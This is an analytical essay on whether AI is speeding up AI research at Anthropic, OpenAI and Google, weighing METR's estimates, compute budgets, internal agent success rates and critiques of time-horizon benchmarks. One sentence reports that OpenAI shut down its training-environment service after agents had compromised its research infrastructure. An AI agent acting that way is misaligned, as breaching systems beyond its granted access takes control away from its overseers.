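METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR called the estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Staff told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they could try many more with AI writing the code. But one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people answered with a quick reaction in a chat program and because individual productivity is a poor measure of a company's progress.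 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure is also a poor measure of the company's progress, since a researcher who writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same training run.

Outsiders can check very little of METR's reasoning about causes. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms. Without that breakdown, readers can't tell whether progress had become easier or Anthropic had just put more resources into it.

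Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would help competitors and might show them how to go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

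Anthropic's safety policy also depends on the cause. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was still less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

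The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, mentions a similar objection from some sceptics, who argue that spending on compute drives Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than the models' capabilities.

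Anthropic had more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, though continued growth in compute helps to keep the trend going.

That leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

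software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45

Here, labour includes work done by AI. If R&D compute stays fixed, AI has to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. But a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a good reason to buy more compute. If it increases R&D compute by the same factor as research labour, AI only has to make researchers twice as productive.

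In this second case, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to R&D compute, leaving 20% unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarises the calculation, notes that it assumes compute doesn't get more expensive as the company buys more. If the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount bought, AI's share would return to 80%.

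Tadepalli infers the increase in R&D compute from what a sensible company would do, and the public part of METR's assessment gives no figure to check it against. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the whole gain. But for a forecast, it matters that part of the gain came from spending on compute, because AI assistance may keep improving when budgets stop growing, whereas the contribution from added compute would stop.

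### How much comes from algorithms

The split between compute and algorithms gives a rough idea of what would happen to time horizons if budgets did stop growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range from 31% to 71%. The rest comes from growth in training compute. The two parts add up to the total growth rate:

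r = r(algorithms) + r(compute)

If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, r would fall to 46% of its current value and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.8 months. The table starts from 27 hours and assumes compute stops growing immediately.

| Share of growth from algorithms | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
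| 71% | 5.1 months | 13 months | 31 months |
| 46% | 7.8 months | 21 months | 49 months |
| 31% | 11.6 months | 31 months | 72 months |

With the central estimate, AI reaches month-long tasks in August 2028 instead of September 2027. Even on the most pessimistic row, a sudden end to compute growth would cause a delay of less than two years, as long as algorithms kept improving. They may not, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. The 46% also comes from earlier data and may not apply to a period when reinforcement learning and AI assistance matter more.

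The same split shows how large a change METR's findings imply. Suppose the total growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9 while the contribution from training compute stayed the same. Algorithms would then have to improve about three times as fast as before:

0.54 + 0.46 · 3 ≈ 1.9

With a total speed-up of 1.4, they would have to improve almost twice as fast. These factors are rough because they come from applying a split estimated for time horizons to a different index. But if METR is right about training compute, nearly all of the acceleration has to come from the part of progress that should be getting harder under the low-hanging-fruit objection.

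Tadepalli accepts that AI research has used up some easy gains. Removing duplicated text from training data was one, and finding the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of data was another. Whether growth slows as a result depends on how much better AI gets for each increase in research effort:

returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

Efficiency here means how much work AI can do with a given amount of compute. Tadepalli estimates that it grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and that research labour at the leading companies grows at 0.86, so staff more than double every year. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, so each doubling of accumulated research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If AI does the research, that is just enough extra work to supply the next doubling of effort. With a ratio below one, growth would slow unless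 companies kept adding people or chips.

The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the ratio is above or below one, as its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration would also require AI to take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough. Tadepalli finds this condition easier to meet, with a central estimate of 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration.

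As with chips, added inputs can make up for a ratio below one. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The economist Robin Hanson, however, argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending, which raises the risk of large cuts.

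The rate at which algorithms make AI more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates, but these are among the figures the company redacted.

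## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google: does the trend hold in real work?

OpenAI has published much more internal data than Anthropic, including how often coding agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. In March 2026, agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of tasks that would take four to eight. In October, they completed 46% and 35%. The best public model has a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks, but agents at OpenAI still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

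For forecasts of month-long tasks, it matters most whether that gap is staying the same or growing.

### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, in September. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures where it could determine the outcome, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The excluded sessions probably include a lot of open-ended work, so the remaining tasks may lean towards checkable work, as METR's do. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

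In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report gives rates for tasks that agents finished on their own. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes that OpenAI had also updated its method, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

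Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
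| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to its difficulty, because four hours of monitoring a training run is mostly waiting, while four hours of writing code involves far more decisions. An average over all these kinds of work therefore depends heavily on how much of each it includes.

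The mix of tasks may well have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, with coding making up the rest, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did find that monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate, so the overall change in the mix could have raised or lowered the average.

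Agents contributed much less to deciding what to try. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff complained that agents lack research taste, which fits METR's finding that agents did poorly on judgment. Yet 27 of the 28 researchers OpenAI asked chose its newest internal model over a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

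### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He gets nine minutes for Google DeepMind from a similar chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He then estimates how the companies' models would do on METR's tasks, using the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his first figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his first figure.

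The two internal figures aren't quite comparable. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the tools agents use sometimes break. An adjustment is reasonable for measuring what the agents can do, but adjusting for ambiguous requests is less reasonable for measuring how useful they are, since a good colleague would ask for clarification. Naam says the uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

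Naam's benchmark estimates are also indirect. METR's latest results imply an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 hours, which is 20 times his figure for OpenAI rather than 33 times, but that is still a very large gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it.

The commentator Richard Hanania has cited Naam's chart as a reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's trend or the ECI. The blogger Noah Smith was more reserved about an earlier essay by Naam, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which Smith published. In it, Naam argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith said he was agnostic because the argument rested on many assumptions.

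### People who know the code and people who don't

Much of the gap may arise because the two scales measure different people's time. METR's scale is based on the time of capable newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know its code, a two-hour task at OpenAI could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale.

A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range. METR's 27 hours is 12 times as long, well within the range of 5 to 18, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole gap at 50% success. The evidence is thin, since METR compared people on only a few issues and says the choice of tasks often makes its horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

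At 80% success, the gap is 20- to 33-fold, so familiarity probably doesn't fully explain it. But the AI 2027 forecast already included a gap of about that size. Eli Lifland set a target of ten years on METR's scale, 20 times the six months he considered enough on real projects. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters expected a difference. The scenario's predicted horizons are more than 100 times too long for OpenAI's real tasks mainly because the forecasters also expected faster growth.

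The advantage of knowing the code should shrink as tasks get longer. A newcomer may spend nearly all of a two-hour task learning how the code works, but on a month-long task they can learn that in the first week or two and then work almost as fast as anyone else. If AI systems can also learn as they go, the gap between METR's tasks and real work could narrow for month-long tasks. Otherwise, missing background knowledge will keep causing mistakes throughout the month.

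Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of the realism problem in 2025. They rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 features that make work messy, such as scarce resources or serious consequences for a single mistake. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But Todd points out that models had improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, though none of those tasks was as messy as original research.

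A similar gain in success rate from a lower starting point can even mean that the horizon is growing faster. Going from 10% to 20% raises the log odds of success by 0.81, while going from 50% to 60% raises them by only 0.41. If success falls equally steeply with task length on both kinds of task, the first gain adds twice as many doublings to the horizon. The messiness test is therefore good evidence that models do worse on messier tasks, but no evidence that they improve more slowly on them.

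### What a gap does to the date

Suppose AI's horizon on real work is shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor G, and both double every D months. The delay is then

D · log₂ G

With a 12-fold gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI reaches every target 13 months later on real work, whether the target is month-long or year-long tasks. With a 33-fold gap, the delay is 18 months.

The delay grows if the horizon on real work doubles more slowly. Suppose that horizon is 12 times shorter today and doubles every five months instead of every 3.6. It would reach a month about 22 months after the horizon on METR's tasks does, and a year about 27 months after. The ratio between the two horizons would nearly double every year. Judging whether AI can take over a month of real work therefore requires knowing the growth rate on real work, which can't be calculated from a single period of data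 such as Google's.

### Growth at OpenAI from March to October

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. So the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but it assumes that researchers delegated tasks of similar difficulty in both months.

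Estimating a growth rate at 50% or 80% success requires fitting a curve through the two figures for each month. The estimate depends on how many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a broken tool or an impossible request. The table shows the estimates if such tasks make up none, a tenth or a fifth of the total in both months and are removed before fitting. The last column extends each trend to 167 hours.

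| Tasks no agent could complete | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months | 2029 |
| None | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
| 10% | 50% | 60 minutes | 181 minutes | 4.4 months | 2028 |
| 10% | 80% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 2033 |
| 20% | 50% | 72 minutes | 248 minutes | 3.9 months | 2028 |
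| 20% | 80% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 2030 |

The horizon at 50% success doubled every four to five months, only a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80% success, the doubling time could be anywhere from 6 to 19 months. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can exceed 80% overall, so an unadjusted 80% horizon would barely grow. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less.

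This is partly why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, finds that real-world progress fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. His estimate of the horizon's level may be about right, and he had more data than the two ranges in the table, because OpenAI reports success for several ranges of task length. But the 80% horizon is a poor measure of growth on such data. Changing October's 35% to 33% would cut the doubling time in the second row from 19 months to under eight.

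*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI since August 2025. By the five-point rule, their 80% horizon on METR's tasks should double every 3.7 months, or grow 3.8-fold in seven months. In the table, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew between 2.6- and 3.4-fold, and the 80% horizon between 1.3- and 2.3-fold. Growth on real tasks was slower than the benchmark rate implies in every row, which supports Naam.

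But the lag depends on letting the success curve flatten between March and October. METR predicted its own results best when it used the same slope for all models. If OpenAI's March and October curves both have a slope of 0.86, which fits the four success rates fairly well, the horizon grows 3.9-fold at every level of success and doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI's data are therefore compatible with no difference in growth rate.

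Naam's four-month window is also short and unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. In August, it moved work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The new restrictions could easily have made agents fail more often for a while, though OpenAI doesn't report whether they did.

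The gap in level is large and well supported, but the evidence for a slower rate is weak at 50% success and somewhat stronger at 80%. An employer who needs an agent to finish four tasks in five should take Naam's figures seriously. Failures from vague instructions and broken tools still waste the employer's time, and better models won't necessarily remove them.

### When the benchmark line is too steep

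A gap between benchmarks and real work can also widen because the benchmark exaggerates progress. In a January 2026 critique, Witkin raises problems with METR's original suite beyond its contrived tasks. METR recruited its timed workers mainly through its staff's professional network, and had about three successful timings per task on HCAST, the largest set of longer tasks. It paid the workers $50–100 an hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly.

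METR's bonuses for speed weaken that objection. The fastest person to complete a task successfully got a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone took. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour could gain $100 by dawdling for an hour but risked losing a $400 bonus. But people who had no hope of being fastest had less reason to hurry.

Slow timings would distort METR's growth rate only if the error changed with task length. Suppose the timings were accurate for one-minute tasks, but tasks timed at eight hours should have taken four. METR would count 8.9 doublings between the two when there were only 7.9, and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.1. Even a fairly large timing error would therefore require only a modest correction.

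Leaked answers could distort METR's trend more. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and found public solutions for 11 of them and public tasks without solutions for another 10. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on this material, so their scores can rise even if their ability doesn't. This problem affects OpenAI's internal tasks much less, because most involve private code and experiments that nobody had run before. Agents improved quickly on those tasks too, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of METR's trend.

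## What evidence would tell steady growth from slowing growth

Leaked answers and faulty timings can each bend METR's line a little, and a gradual slowdown would also bend it only a little at first. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in a year. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% longer than the one before, the horizon would grow sevenfold.

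The table gives horizons in hours. The last column follows a logistic curve with the same early growth rate and a ceiling just short of a month of work.

| Months after November 2026 | Every doubling 3.6 months | Each doubling 20% longer | Levelling off at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 | 81 | 63 |
| 12 | 270 | 190 | 110 |
| 18 | 860 | 380 | 140 |
| 24 | 2,700 | 680 | 150 |

After a year, the first two curves differ by a factor of less than 1.5, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. On METR's original tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a factor of more than 11. The larger suite that METR introduced in January narrowed it to 170 to 729 minutes, still a factor of about four.

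The first two curves reach a month of work after 9.5 and 11 months, but take about 16 months to differ by a factor of two. If growth is slowing this gradually, AI will reach month-long tasks before anyone can see the slowdown in the trend. A ceiling just below a month would show up sooner.

### How long it takes to detect a change in the slope

An error that affects all models alike shifts METR's line but doesn't change its slope, so forecasters know the doubling time better than any single horizon. But detecting a change in the slope takes time. Suppose a new leading model comes out every two months and typically lands half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) above or below its trend line. If growth slowed as in the table's second case, a year of new models would give a slope about half a doubling per year lower than the record since 2024. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation,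 would be about 0.7 doublings per year, so nobody could tell the slowdown from noise. After 18 months, the drop would be 0.8 doublings per year and the standard error 0.4, just about enough to detect the slowdown.

METR's published intervals also suggest that one year of data would be too little to tell the two cases apart. Over the first year, the doubling time averages 130 days if growth slows and 110 days if it is steady. METR's interval for models released since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which includes both values even though it is estimated from three years of data.

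### What the re-analyses of METR's data found

The task lengths METR uses are often averages of a few successful attempts, or guesses, but its method treats them as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would shift the forecast date for month-long tasks by less than a month.

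The horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened them by 28–47%. Every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individuals differ from one another.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer would need, and time horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Only METR has the data to check this. The analysis also kept METR's choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR switched to a new task suite in January, the doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell by about a fifth.

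Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another part of the method. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians replaced this with

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, α is the ability of the AI system, t is the time a person needs and β is a constant shared by all systems. The function f converts length into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide its shape, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

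They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, their curve scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

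None of this undermines the exponential trend, because release dates aren't used in the calculation and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth. When they plotted ability (α) instead of the time horizon, the chart was almost identical to METR's. The flat stretch is short, and each system's ability depends on its results on all the tasks.

But the same thing could happen further up the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. If tasks of 100 to 300 hours are all about equally hard for AI, the horizon will rise quickly through that range. If difficulty climbs steeply there, METR's line will flatten even though AI is improving as fast as before. In that case AI would take longer to reach month-long tasks, but not because researchers had run out of easy improvements.

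Nguyen and Fithian also show that running a model on the same task again adds little information. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all of its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. METR therefore needs to add tasks rather than repeat attempts to measure the slope better.

### Too few tasks where they matter

At the end of 2025, a critic counted 14 tasks in METR's original suite that took between one and four hours, the range that the best models' time horizons had moved through that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded at about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the few two- to four-hour tasks, and those few failures pulled its time horizon down to 59 minutes.

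A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since many other curves fitted to the same results also produce it. This defends the trend well, but not any single horizon. Another reader refitted the data without the shortest tasks. Success fell by about the same amount with each doubling of task length, but length explained only half of the variation between tasks, instead of 83%.

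The shortage of human timings is worse for long tasks. In its original suite, METR had timed people on only six of the tasks of eight hours or more. The January suite had about twice as many tasks of that length, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The tasks added in November are much longer than the original ones, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates too.

After a year, steady growth and slowing growth differ by only half a doubling, so errors in these estimates can make one look like the other. If METR overestimated the length of the newest and longest tasks by 45%, that error alone would make slowing growth look steady, and an error of the same size in the other direction would make steady growth look like it was slowing. Running older models on each new suite, as METR did with 14 of them in January, shows how much changing the tasks affects the measured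 trend, but not whether the new lengths are right.

### Does slowing depend on the scale?

More data would not help if the scale is arbitrary. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. A test can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and whether growth is accelerating or slowing depends on the size of each improvement.

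Lewis points out that a model's time horizon depends almost entirely on the percentage of METR's tasks it completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six more percentage points. The same progress therefore looks roughly linear in percentages but exponential in hours. Lewis suspects the exponential growth appears because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. If hours were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (293 to 719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, which Lewis finds absurd.

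The 2024 speed-up might also be an artifact of the tests. METR's original suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones. A long task is a chain of steps, so small gains on each step compound. If a task has 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate on the whole task from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved to the long tasks. Lewis suggests the ECI may have a similar flaw, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

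The dates don't fit this explanation of METR's speed-up very well. The shortest tasks take at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to October 2024, long after models' horizons had passed the length of the shortest tasks. The join between the two sets could explain why growth was faster after 2023 than before, but it doesn't explain a change in late 2024 well.

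A more general reply to Lewis is that a forecast of month-long tasks doesn't need equal units. The date when a model first succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 167 hours is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or percentages, because changing the scale moves the 167-hour mark along with the data.

Units matter for extrapolation because a line that is straight on one scale bends on another. Forecasters can choose a scale by how well it has predicted past growth. Since early 2025, a straight line through the logarithms of the hours has predicted too little growth, and a straight line through the hours themselves has done worse. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also lets researchers check whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally hard for AI, at least on METR's tasks. Lewis's argument is much stronger against claims that AI in general is improving exponentially. For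 those claims, Lewis prefers economic measures, because everyone knows what it would mean for unemployment to double.

### Six tests

In the table, slowing growth means that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, unless a cell mentions a ceiling.

| Test | If growth is steady | If growth is slowing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in successive years | 3.6 months in both years | 4.3 months, then 6.5 | Available, if the tasks stay comparable |
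| Progress per unit of compute and research effort | Growth continues without a faster rise in inputs | Growth falls, or continues only because inputs rise faster | Mostly secret |
| Cost of completing the longest tasks | A stable or falling share of a person's pay | A rising share, if developers spend more to keep growth up | Partly available |
| Independent measures | None of them slows | Several slow at about the same time | Available, with gaps |
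| Success on month-long tasks in November 2027 | 60% | 53%, or 41% with a ceiling of 160 hours | Needs new tasks and timings |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Misses on both sides | Results fall further and further short | Needs new forecasts |

Comparing doubling times works only if the periods don't overlap. METR's estimates "since 2023" and "since 2024" share most of their models, so the difference between them understates any change. Forecasters should also fix the dates in advance, because with a dozen models and a free choice of where to split them, it is easy to find a change in the growth rate that isn't real.

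The time horizon could keep growing at a constant rate for years while each doubling took more work, as happened with computer chips, so tracking inputs can reveal a slowdown that the horizon doesn't show. But research effort is becoming hard to count as agents do more of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June agents had still done less work than people.

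Time horizons grew by well under one doubling over the summer. If a day of agent work counted the same as a day of human work, OpenAI's research effort would have at least doubled in that time, so research productivity would have fallen steeply. If agent days count for little, productivity may not have fallen at all. Outsiders can't tell how much it fell, if at all, without knowing how much the agents' work contributes and how much computing power goes into experiments. Anthropic redacted the comparable figures from METR's study of its own acceleration.

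Costs are easier to interpret. In 2025, most successful runs on METR's tasks cost less than a tenth of a person's pay for the same work. Suppose that share is now a tenth for tasks at the 27-hour horizon, and that it doubles each time the horizon doubles because developers can lengthen the horizon only by spending more on each attempt. The share would reach 62% for month-long tasks, and AI would cost as much as a person at 270 hours. Growth in the horizon could look steady for another year, until the longest tasks were no longer worth giving to AI. METR or the developers could show whether this is happening by publishing the cost per success, including failed attempts, for tasks of different lengths.

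### Measures that can disagree

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If growth holds steady, the best score will gain another 14 points in the coming year. If its growth slowed in the same proportion as time-horizon growth does in the slowing case, it would gain about 12 points in the first year and 8 in the second.

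Time horizons and ECI have agreed only roughly so far. Epoch AI finds that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Epoch AI also notes that the measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. These measures would probably slow together if that training stopped producing easy gains, and their continued rise would be little evidence of progress on other kinds of work. Success rates on real tasks inside AI companies would be a useful check if the companies measured them the same way in each report.

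In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made public a more independent measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss (log-perplexity) measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Measuring loss doesn't require timing people or deciding what counts as success. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

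The loss in OpenAI's series falls much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only in small part to AI doing the research. The faster fall is evidence against the claim that pretraining had run out of easy improvements, but the loss is an incomplete measure of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Time horizons rose from minutes to hours in that period, but the loss didn't reflect this because it leaves out reasoning. Someone who followed only the loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

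After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, the pieces that a model predicts, and the chart may not correct for that. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Comparisons between companies are possible in principle. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because no one can predict text perfectly. OpenAI expects further new capabilities at a loss of around 0.68–0.70. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 27% of what is left. If the floor is 0.65, those figures become 58% and 64%, so the second step is the larger one. Wherever the floor is, the loss curve will flatten as it gets close, and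 OpenAI expects small gains to matter more there. A flattening curve would therefore be weak evidence that AI was improving more slowly.

### Timed tasks and dated forecasts

The most direct test is to give AI tasks that people have spent weeks on. Today, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at about 42% of week-long (40-hour) tasks, assuming its success rate falls with task length as in METR's earlier data. By November 2027, the success rate on these tasks should be 84% if growth is steady and 79% if it is slowing, so week-long tasks will soon be too easy to tell the two apart.

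Month-long tasks are more useful. In November 2027, the expected success rate on them would be 60% under steady growth, 53% under a gradual slowdown and 41% under a ceiling of 160 hours. With 40 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about eight percentage points, which would be enough to tell steady growth from the ceiling but not from the gradual slowdown. A year later, the expected rates would be 92%, 77% and 48%, and the same 40 tasks could separate all three.

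Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks, getting three successful timings for each of 40 week-long tasks would take about 9,600 hours and cost almost $1 million at $100 an hour. Timing 40 month-long tasks would cost about $4 million, not counting the work of designing them. That is a large expense for a non-profit but a very small one for an AI company. Researchers could reuse the timings for every later model, as long as they kept the tasks secret.

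Registering forecasts in advance is the easiest test to run. A useful forecast specifies the tasks, the success rate, the date and a range, so that nobody can choose a more favorable measure afterwards. A single miss would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because forecasts of other technologies are often off by many months even when the growth rate holds. Much stronger evidence would be a series of forecasts that assumed constant growth, with results falling further below the forecast each time.

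Forecasts of AI capability need a measure that will still work at the date they forecast, and Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 didn't have one. METR could reduce this problem by keeping the same set of tasks in every new suite, including some that no current model can do.
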